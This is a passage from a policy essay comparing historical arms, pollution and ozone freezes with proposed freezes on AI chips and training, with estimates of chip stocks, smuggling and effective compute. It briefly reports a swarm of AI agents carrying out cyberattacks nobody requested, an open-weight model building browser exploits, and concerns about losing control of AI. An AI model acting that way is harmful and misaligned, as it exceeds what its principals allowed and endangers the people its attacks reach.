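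The United States could accept fewer launchers because many of its missiles carried more warheads, which the agreement did not limit. A newspaper report of the signing, *Nixon and Brezhnev sign historic arms treaty* (1972), pointed this out. Since 1970 the Americans had been installing missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target. The Soviet Union had not yet tested one.

The US Air Force had 1,000 silos for its Minuteman missiles, which originally carried one warhead each. By 1975 it had put a newer model with three warheads into 550 of them, so the same 1,000 silos held 2,100 warheads. The Navy did more with its submarines, fitting 496 of its 656 tubes with a missile that usually carried about ten. American official estimates of the time, which include weapons carried by bombers, show roughly how the totals changed during the freeze:

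| Strategic warheads | 1972 | 1977 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,700 | 8,500 | 49% |
| Soviet Union | 2,500 | 4,000 | 60% |

The agreement also let both countries modernize their launchers within size limits, as the summary *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains. Soviet engineers slightly enlarged some existing silos and fitted them with a missile that had six warheads and roughly three times the payload of its predecessor.

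The freeze was only part of the cause. The United States had chosen multiple warheads in the 1960s and would probably have installed them without the freeze. But once neither country could dig more silos, the obvious way to add weapons was to put more warheads on each missile.

### Old power plants

In the 1970s the United States set strict emissions standards for new power plants but exempted existing plants unless their owners modified them in a way that increased pollution. The law professor Richard Revesz said in a discussion in the Environmental Law Reporter (2016) that an exemption like this helps "to buy the support of existing sources". Supporters of the standards also expected cleaner plants to replace the old ones eventually.

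Economists call such rules "vintage-differentiated" because their strictness depends on when the equipment was built. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains why these rules delay the retirement of old equipment, even though they rely on it. An owner keeps a machine running until the rising cost of maintaining it equals what it earns. If a rule makes new machines more expensive, investors build fewer of them until the price of the product rises enough to make a new one profitable. The higher price also makes old machines worth running for longer.

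Suppose an old plant earns $30 million a year before maintenance, which costs $1 million in the first year and $1 million more each year after that. The owner will close it after 30 years. If strict standards for new plants raise the price of electricity enough that the old plant earns $36 million a year, the owner will run it for 36 years.

Most of the research Stavins surveyed found that owners kept old plants longer. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue calculated in 1993 that environmental regulation had increased the age of power plants by more than 22 per cent between 1969 and 1983, but they mostly did not find that older plants polluted significantly more. One possible reason is that new coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s. Maloney and Brady, using different data, had concluded in 1988 that delaying the replacement of old plants harmed the environment. The evidence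 that exempt plants lasted longer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made the air dirtier.

Owners also ran the old plants harder. Amendments passed in 1977 required new coal plants to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from smoke. Scrubbers were so expensive to run that many older plants without them could produce electricity more cheaply. A 1993 study by Stanton confirmed that companies favoured the old plants, wasting some of the benefit of the scrubbers they had paid for.

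The rule on modifications should have stopped owners from rebuilding exempt plants indefinitely, but it did not clearly separate modification from routine maintenance. In 1999 the government began legal action against companies that it accused of passing off major rebuilding as routine maintenance. The George W. Bush administration then widened the maintenance exemption so much that Regulation (2006), a policy magazine, described it as a safe harbour for polluters.

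Stavins argues that the same rule led owners to put off improvements that would have saved fuel and reduced pollution. An owner who made an old plant more efficient might run it more, which would raise its total emissions and bring it under the standards for new plants. Later research only partly supports this argument. In 2012 the economists James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found some evidence that stricter enforcement had reduced investment in exempt plants, but no discernible effect on their emissions.

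When exempt assets wear out quickly, the harm from exempting them is short-lived. In 1982 Howard Gruenspecht estimated that stricter American emissions standards for new cars would reduce sales by 2 to 5 per cent over the first five years, as people held on to their old cars. Carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1 per cent higher over the first four years than without the new standards, but 4.5 per cent lower by 1990. A coal plant can run for half a century, so the wait for a benefit could be much longer.

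### Halons and CFCs

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments limited and later ended production of CFCs and halons, two families of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam, and halons in fire extinguishers. Production of halon 1301, which protects aircraft engines and cargo holds, ended in developed countries in 1994 and worldwide in 2010, according to the fire-safety consultancy Jensen Hughes.

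The Protocol did not require anyone to give up the chemicals already in their equipment and storage. Specialists call these chemicals the "bank". Owners could keep using and recycling them, and in 1992 governments adopted *Decision IV/26. International recycled halon bank management* to encourage this.

The United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) tracks what has happened to halon 1301 since, and separates the total bank from the part available for refilling other systems.

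| Date of estimate | Total bank (tonnes) | Available (tonnes) | Supply expected to run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | about 31,700 | 4,200–8,600 | 2031–2039 |

The total has fallen by about 2.5 per cent a year, a rate that would halve it in 27 years, but the available supply halved between 2015 and 2022. If an aircraft's system leaks or goes off, its owner refills it from the available supply. Nearly all the losses therefore come out of that supply, and the amount installed in lasting uses hardly changes.

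Aviation still depends on the bank because it lacks a ready substitute. A 2025 industry paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) reported that more than twenty years of research had yielded only two possible substitutes for use in the cargo holds of existing aircraft: an inert gas such as nitrogen, and a blend of carbon dioxide and the chemical 2-BTP. American regulators have approved the blend for aircraft under certain conditions, but UNEP warns that proposed European restrictions on another group of chemicals could prevent its use in cargo holds.

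As supplies run down, some holders want to reopen production. In 2025 ICAO's member governments called for work on an "essential use" exemption from the Protocol, which would let companies make new halon for cargo holds. The US Environmental Protection Agency is trying to protect existing stocks. It has demanded information about projects that destroy halon in exchange for carbon credits, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *The carbon credit scheme that nearly erased Halon-1301 fire suppression agent stocks*.

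The CFC banks are leaking, some much faster than others. Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks*, cite losses of 10 to 20 per cent a year for some equipment and as little as 2 per cent for the longest-lasting kinds, such as foam. If a bank loses a fraction r each year and nobody adds to it, the share left after t years is

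(1 − r)^t

A CFC bank that leaks 15 per cent a year has a fifth of its contents left after ten years, while one that leaks 2 per cent a year still has more than four fifths. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* estimates that leaks from CFC banks could delay the recovery of the ozone hole by up to six years and add greenhouse gases equivalent to 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the European Union had promised to cut between 2019 and 2030.

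Nobody counted the banks when production ended, and estimates of their size still vary widely. Lickley and colleagues simulated a million possible histories of production and leakage, and gave most weight to those that matched measurements of the gases in the air. They concluded that the banks were probably larger than earlier assessments had suggested, because companies had made more than governments reported. Production exceeded the reported amount by about 9 per cent for CFC-12 and perhaps 50 per cent for halon 1211, although the halon figure depends on an uncertain estimate of how long the gas stays in the atmosphere.

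That uncertainty makes it easier to cheat. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, an earlier paper by Lickley and other colleagues, notes that emissions of CFC-11 had increased even though countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Scientists had to work out whether the gas was leaking from old foam or coming from new factories. They traced part of it to eastern Asia, where somebody was probably making it illegally. Inspectors of a fissile cutoff would also have trouble telling new material from old in an uncounted stock, but they could not look for it by sampling the air. Air measurements can also confirm that a ban is working. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* that emissions of another CFC had kept falling there.

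A different exemption in the Protocol has become a bigger problem over time. It lets companies keep producing ozone-destroying chemicals as raw materials for other products. Unlike a bank, which can only shrink once production stops, this use can keep growing. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments allowed the exemption assuming that only 0.5 per cent of the chemicals would escape. The real figure is typically 3.6 per cent, and this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to a summary of the study by the trade publication Refindustry. If this continues, the ozone layer outside the tropics and polar regions will return to its 1980 level in 2073, compared with 2066 if companies cut the leaks to 0.5 per cent.

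### Which effects appeared

The three cases do not all show the same effects:

| | Missile launchers | Power plants | Halons and CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush before the date | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | Little incentive |
| Longer use of exempt assets | Unclear | Yes | Yes, for halon in aircraft |
| Improvement of what is unlimited | Yes, strongly | Some rebuilding | No |
| Slow decline | No | Yes, but delayed | Yes |

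The evidence of a rush to build before the deadline is weakest for the 1972 freeze. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Soviet Union greatly increased its missile force in the years before the freeze and overtook the United States in land-based missiles. But that build-up began in the mid-1960s, before the talks opened, so it was not simply a race to beat the deadline. The deadline for starting new silos also came only five weeks after the signing, which left little time for a late rush.

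The Montreal Protocol based its first limits on production in 1986, the year before governments signed it, so a company could not earn a larger allowance by producing more after 1986. It could still have exaggerated its 1986 figures, and Lickley and colleagues think over-reporting was more likely for a base year than for any other. The American cutoff proposals had distant or open-ended dates, which left much more opportunity to rush production before the cutoff.

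Whether owners could improve the exempt assets depended on what the rule counted. The 1972 agreement counted launchers, so both governments could install better missiles and add warheads. Halon cannot be improved, and its owner can do little except use it more carefully. The cutoff allowed refabrication, so it would have been closer to the launcher freeze.

An exempt stock gradually shrinks only if it wears out and nobody can replace it. Halon and CFCs meet both conditions. Launchers did not, because governments could rebuild them and put new missiles inside. Tritium is the only material in a bomb that decays fast enough to matter.

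### From a freeze to deeper limits

Governments went further in all three cases, but the delays varied. American officials hoped to reach a new arms agreement before the Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, according to a draft in the Ford Library. To meet that date, they were willing to leave out a new Soviet bomber and shorter-range cruise missiles for the time being, but they still missed it. A second treaty, signed in 1979, limited the number of warheads on each missile, but the US Senate never approved it. The two countries did not agree to reduce their strategic warheads until 1991, 19 years after the freeze.

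The power-plant exemption lasted almost as long. In 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide from old and new power plants together and let their owners trade permits to pollute. An owner who cut an old plant's emissions could sell the spare permits, so keeping a dirty plant open had a cost. Stavins considers this a better model than separate standards for new plants.

Governments moved fastest on ozone. In the 1987 treaty they agreed only to freeze halon production and halve CFC production, but by 1992 they had decided to end both within a few years in developed countries. They later extended the treaty to HFCs, which had replaced many of the banned chemicals but warm the climate. Most developing countries are now under a freeze on HFCs, with a first cut of 10 per cent due in 2029. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, said countries had phased out 99.5 per cent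 of ozone-depleting substances.

Substitutes probably explain much of the difference in speed. Chemical companies could sell replacements for most uses of CFCs, so a tighter limit did not put them out of business. Progress has been slower in aviation, where no replacement is ready. Neither superpower had a substitute for nuclear warheads. The multiple warheads they added to missiles during the freeze also made the next agreement harder to verify, because satellite images show how many silos there are but not how many warheads each missile carries. Negotiators eventually dealt with this by assuming that every missile of a given type carried the largest number of warheads tested on it.

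## What a freeze on new AI chips or training would leave in place

A freeze on AI could limit new chips, new training runs or both. Either way, everything that existed on the starting date would remain available, including the chips, the weights of trained models (the numbers that make up a model, which anyone with a copy can run), the methods and data used for training, and the people who know how to do it. Chips are a good deal like fissile material, but weights are more like a bomb design because they can be copied.

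### Counting the chips

Few companies can make AI chips, and an owner cannot copy one. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power available for AI, Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of the total, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest. All three companies rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture their processors. Three other firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processors. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats this memory as the bottleneck on production. Huawei has a partly separate supply in China. Even so, inspectors measuring new output would have only a few factories to watch, as they would have had in 1957.

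Analysts count the stock of AI chips in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The world total in January 2026 was more than 15 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million.

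Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2025 was three times that of a year earlier. In November 2026 its *Data Insights* put the latest yearly growth at 2.6 times, which would bring the stock to about 57 million by the end of 2026. Both this extrapolation and the figures behind it are rough. Epoch AI works from company accounts and analysts' reports, and most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5.

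Inspectors with access to sales records could do much better. Chips are countable items, like sealed fuel rods, so the recorded and actual numbers should match exactly. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, also held 71 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. So governments could probably establish how many AI chips exist, which they could never do for plutonium, though finding them all would be harder.

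Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 chips into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median estimate of 140,000 for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent is, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

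The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, looks very like a failed material balance. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000, or 37 per cent, unaccounted for. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Customs records show a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

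Serial numbers are of limited help because they can be copied. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told a US House committee in 2025 that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other equipment. CNAS wants chips to carry software that proves where they are, which would be harder to fool with a copied label.

The missing share is about the same as the 2.5 per cent of American plutonium that was unaccounted for in the 1996 history. But unlike a hidden bomb, which is useful even in storage, a hidden chip is useful only when it runs, and then it needs electricity and gives off heat. A hundred thousand H100s draw 70 megawatts, and a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips, so the total would be about 140 megawatts, a fifteenth of what the Portsmouth diffusion plant needed at its design capacity.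 A data centre that size would still be hard to conceal, although a thousand chips in a warehouse would be easy to hide.

### How long the chips last

Most chips from 2026 will have failed within a couple of decades, whereas plutonium from 1959 is still usable. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes David Bader, a professor of data science, as saying that about 9 per cent of AI processors fail each year. At that rate, the stock would halve in a little over seven years if owners could not replace failed chips. Tritium, the one ingredient of a bomb that decays quickly, has a half-life of about twelve years.

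The true rate of loss could be lower, because a failure may mean only that a job crashed or that a technician had to replace a part. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which analysed two and a half years of errors on a supercomputer called Delta, projects that a larger system would need 5 to 20 per cent more chips than its work requires to keep running through failures. That allowance covers chips out of action at any moment, not chips lost for good. There is also anecdotal evidence that chips can last a long time. The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia first made in 2020. Google has claimed to have eight-year-old chips in full use.

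Owners often retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip becomes worthless when its electricity and cooling cost more than the market price of its output. New chips push that price down, so estimates of economic life (typically three to five years) are shorter than estimates of physical life (typically five to ten). Bader estimates that a chip is useful for training for only 18 to 24 months, and then for running models for another five years.

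A freeze would remove the competition from new chips, and owners would keep old ones running for as long as they physically could, as American power companies did with exempt coal plants. Old chips would also return to more demanding work. They have always been more useful for it than Bader's figure suggests. IFP, an American think tank, found that earlier generations stayed in use for training the most advanced models for roughly four years. The physical failure rate is therefore the right one for forecasting the effects of a freeze.

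### Weights, methods and people

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing and the copy is as good as the original, so weights are the least like fissile material of the four. A government that handed over 100 kg of plutonium in 1960 would have had 100 kg less, but a company that hands over a model's weights, or deletes them in front of inspectors, may still have another copy, and nobody can show that it doesn't.

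Developers have also published the weights of many models, and nobody can recall those. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, reverse-engineered security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI's cyber rankings place GLM 5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models. So a freeze would leave fairly advanced abilities available to anyone with suitable hardware.

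Model weights can't be used without chips, just as a bomb design can't be used without plutonium, and the number of chips limits how many copies of a model can run at once. So any control over existing models would have to work mainly through the chips.

Training methods are also easy to copy and impossible to count, and unlike weights they improve even when no new chips or models are being made. Under a chip freeze, they would play a role similar to that of refabrication under the cutoff. In the 1950s designers learned to get more bombs from the same metal, and AI researchers keep learning to get better models from the same number of operations. Training data is just as easy to copy, although it slowly goes out of date.

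Besides chips, skilled staff are the only asset that an owner cannot copy. Inspectors could count them roughly, but nobody can hand them over, and they would disperse if a limit made their work pointless. Strauss expected a full test ban to have that effect on the staff of the American weapons laboratories. However, AI agents now do some of researchers' work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the use of agents at OpenAI had recently been doubling about every month. More use does not necessarily mean more results, but to the extent that agents can do research, a company can copy skilled labour and run it on its chips.

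| | Can inspectors count it? | Can the owner copy it? | Does it wear out? | What does handing some over prove? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | New output well, old stock poorly | No | Hardly at all | The owner has that much less |
| AI chips | Yes, but some are hard to find | No | Yes, up to about 9% a year | The owner has that many fewer |
| Model weights | No | Yes, almost free | No | Nothing about other copies |
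| Methods and data | No | Yes | Methods improve; data dates slowly | Nothing, since the owner still knows them |
| Skilled staff | Roughly | No, but AI can do part of their work | They leave and retire | Nobody can hand them over |

### Example 1: two years without new chips

Suppose that chip production stops, a tenth of the stock fails every year, and better methods triple what developers get from each training operation every year. After two years they have 81 per cent of the hardware and nine times the efficiency:

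effective compute = 0.9² × 3² = 0.81 × 9 ≈ 7.3 times the starting level

"Effective compute" here means the amount of computing that would have been needed at the start to get the same result.

Published estimates give a similar answer. Bader's failure rate of 9 per cent leaves 83 per cent of the chips. For efficiency, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of eight in two years, and 0.83 × 8 is about 6.6. Their range for the halving time was wide, from 5 to 14 months, and it affects the result far more than the failure rate does:

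| Chips lost per year | Compute needed halves every | Efficiency after two years | Effective compute after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 9 times | 7.3 times |
| 9% | 8 months | 8 times | 6.6 times |
| None | 8 months | 8 times | 8 times |
| 9% | 5 months | 28 times | 23 times |
| 9% | 14 months | 3.3 times | 2.7 times |

With 9 per cent of chips failing each year, effective compute would fall only if efficiency improved by less than 10 per cent a year. A chip freeze would therefore not produce the kind of slow decline that the end of halon production did, unless progress in methods almost stopped.

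### Whether efficiency would keep improving

All of these results depend on the assumption that methods would improve as fast on a fixed stock of chips as they did on a growing one, and there is good reason to doubt it. A new technique might halve the computing power needed for a small training run but cut it by nine tenths for a very large one. The measured gain would then rise from twofold to tenfold as developers moved from small runs to large ones, even if no one invented another technique, and it would stop rising if runs stopped growing.

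Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the past improvement depended on growth in compute. Earlier work implied a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations in small models and added others from published research, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with scale. The eight-month halving time is therefore partly a result of growth in compute, and a freeze would remove that part.

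Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and serving customers. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Under a freeze, researchers who wanted to run more experiments would have to take chips from those serving customers.

The main counterargument is that AI may speed up AI research, which could offset the loss of hardware growth under a freeze. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored above the recent trend on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to AI research could accelerate progress, but they caution that this score is only one data point.

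The score also can't separate the effect of AI's help from that of more hardware, because Anthropic was getting more chips at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. AI researchers need chips to run on and for the experiments they propose, and nobody has seen how much they could achieve with a fixed number. Efficiency would probably keep improving under a freeze, but more slowly. If the halving time doubled to 16 months, effective compute would still be about 2.8 times its starting level after two years.

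### Example 2: how long a very large training run takes

Suppose a government wants to prevent any training run of 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. In a large run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of that:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 290 days

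A hundred thousand H100s are less than half of one per cent of the stock at the end of 2025. Larger groups would finish sooner:

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| The example | 100,000 | 290 |
| Megaspeed's missing processors | 111,000 | 260 |
| Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips | 660,000 | 44 |
| All the chips OpenAI used, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 17 |

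These times are rough estimates. Training in 8-bit precision, which the major developers now use, could halve them. Chips in different places are harder to use together because they have to exchange data constantly, and smugglers have presumably sold theirs to many buyers. But the table shows why a small error in the count would matter, since the missing processors from a single company could complete the forbidden run in under nine months if somebody has them all in one building.

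Better methods would also weaken a limit set in operations. If efficiency rose eightfold in two years, developers could match the results of today's 10²⁷-operation run with about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. The 100,000 chips could do this in 36 days instead of 290, or 12,500 chips could do it in 290 days, drawing about 18 megawatts instead of 140. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly and look for smaller and smaller sites.

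### What a training cap would leave open

A training cap limits the compute used to train a new model. By itself, it would not stop companies from buying chips or running the models they already have.

Li and Bye estimate how much work that could involve. They take the memory that manufacturers expect to ship from 2025 to 2027, work out how many of Nvidia's recent GB300 processors it could supply, and multiply by the number of AI agents each could run. With today's best models, running day and night, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the figure rises to 8 billion. The estimate measures hours worked rather than what the agents would accomplish, and construction delays could keep some of the chips idle, but a cap on training would allow all of this work.

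Companies could also run existing models more without buying anything. If OpenAI moved its research chips to serving customers, it would roughly double its capacity to serve them. Or it could let the models work longer on each problem, which often produces better answers from the same weights.

Further training of existing models is harder to classify. Developers routinely train finished models further, on new data or by rewarding them for completing tasks. If a cap of 10²⁷ operations applied to each run separately, a company could take a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and add three runs of 9 × 10²⁶. Each run would be legal, even though the total would be 3.2 × 10²⁷. A cap on the total would prevent this, but inspectors would then need a reliable history of every model, including those trained before the cap. Accounting for past fissile production poses the same problem, although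 training logs are probably easier to keep than the British uranium records were.

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student gains much of the teacher's ability with far less compute than the teacher needed. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model, and one of them beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Under a cap that ignored distillation, a student could count as a small new model even if its teacher had been trained before the cap with more compute than the cap allows. Since a student mostly gains abilities its teacher already has, distillation is better for spreading abilities than for creating new ones. In nuclear terms, it bears more on the fourth-country problem, the spread of weapons to more countries, than on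 the race between the leaders.

Enforcing any of these distinctions would be difficult because the same chips can both train and run models. Inspectors would face much the same problem as with the tritium reactors at Savannah River. To know what a data centre was doing, they would have to examine the computations themselves, since they would learn very little from metering its power supply.

### Why stopping growth would still matter

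A freeze would leave 57 million H100-equivalents in place, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in half a day if anyone could use them all at once. The best argument for a freeze is still that most of the compute companies will use a few years from now does not yet exist.

Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new compute added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppose the stock is 57 million at the end of 2026, with about 35 million of it added that year, and that 9 per cent fails annually. If production stopped, 47 million would be left after two years. If additions kept growing at the same rate, the stock would reach about 350 million, more than seven times as many. Shortages of memory chips, electricity or money might prevent growth on that scale. But even if additions stayed at 35 million a year, the stock would reach 114 million, well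 over twice what a freeze would leave.

Operations per second also understate what new chips add. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when operations per second grew 2.6 times, because newer chips are better suited to that work. A freeze would also give up that improvement.

A freeze would slow progress considerably even if it could not stop it. If chips and methods both kept improving at recent rates, effective compute would rise nearly fiftyfold in two years. With no new chips, the same rise would take about four years if methods kept improving at the recent rate, and about nine if progress slowed so that the compute needed for a given result halved every 16 months. A freeze would therefore delay the rise by two years in the first case and about seven in the second, which is long enough to negotiate something stricter or learn to control the systems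 better.

The case for freezing AI chip production resembles the case for a fissile cutoff in 1959, when the United States and the Soviet Union had yet to make most of their weapon-grade uranium. Either freeze would leave a substantial stock in place but prevent the larger amount that would otherwise be made later. Its value would also depend heavily on the date. Both uranium stocks roughly doubled during the 21 months by which the Americans postponed their cutoff. At recent rates, the stock of AI chips would double in about nine months.

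## How AI proposals treat existing chips and models, and who would accept them

Most proposals for limiting AI apply to what companies will train next and leave alone the chips and models they already have. The main exception is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The treaty would count the existing stock and put it under inspection, which American officials decided not to attempt for fissile material in 1957.

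### A treaty that gathers up the old chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep using today's safe applications. Governments would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into monitored facilities. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would monitor runs above 10²².

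The limits on chips and training fit together. If 16 H100s achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, as in the earlier examples, they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second:

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years

A group of chips small enough to escape declaration would need about five years to complete a forbidden training run. If better methods cut the compute required to an eighth, the same chips could get the same result in under eight months. This is presumably one reason the draft also restricts research.

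The authors want existing chips monitored because the parties would not trust each other, and because a chip bought before the treaty can train a forbidden model just as well as one bought afterwards. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed looser limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training a model at 10²⁷ operations and running one at 10²⁰ operations per second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. He wants to prevent systems that combine high intelligence with broad ability and autonomy, while still allowing useful AI tools. Owners could keep their chips but could not use too many together. The training cap was higher than the compute used to train the largest models of early 2025, so it exempted every model then in use. By the end of that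 year OpenAI had enough chips to reach the cap in 17 days, so a government that adopted it now might have to decide what to do about models already above it.

The European Union's AI Act already has a rule for old models. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them, among other duties. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 make this exemption more generous by treating further training by the same company as part of the life of the same model, so a developer could keep improving an old model during the two years. The guidelines also excuse developers from retraining old models, or from supplying information about past training that they no longer have, if they explain why. Officials who tried to reconstruct British uranium production also had to allow for missing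 records.

### Slowing down on the same chips

The plans that AI companies put forward in late 2026 are milder, and most would not affect existing chips. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

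Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes stopping or pausing, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He instead proposes legislation that includes a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors. He suggests starting with 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay gave the company time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

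A waiting period for new models exempts every older one. During the wait, a new model's predecessor can keep writing code and running experiments on the same chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much time different measures would gain. The first three estimates below come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the last from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

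| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Research on capabilities held to 15% of compute | Runaway self-improvement by AI | About a year |

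These are rough medians from wide ranges, and they assume that companies apply the waiting periods throughout. But the order makes sense, because researchers can keep improving their methods while one training run is delayed, whereas a limit on research compute slows that work directly.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) does a cruder calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of models separate Anthropic from losing control, waiting 14 days for each adds up to 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei holds that longer waits should bind everyone.

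The plan with the largest estimated delay is the only one of the four that changes what existing chips do. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check. The companies would then move chips from improving capabilities to other work, such as safety research and serving customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share used for capabilities falls from 64 per cent to 19 per cent, while the share serving customers rises from 19 per cent to 51 per cent. The plan is much like the American one to send fissile material to peaceful uses, except that it also covers existing stock and an owner could move the chips back overnight.

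### Limits on what a model can do

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to limit AI capability itself. In their November 2026 essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that AI should increase people's power over their lives, and that this is a reason both to build it and to limit how far it surpasses them. Companies would need to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman think the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

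Their proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next words probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

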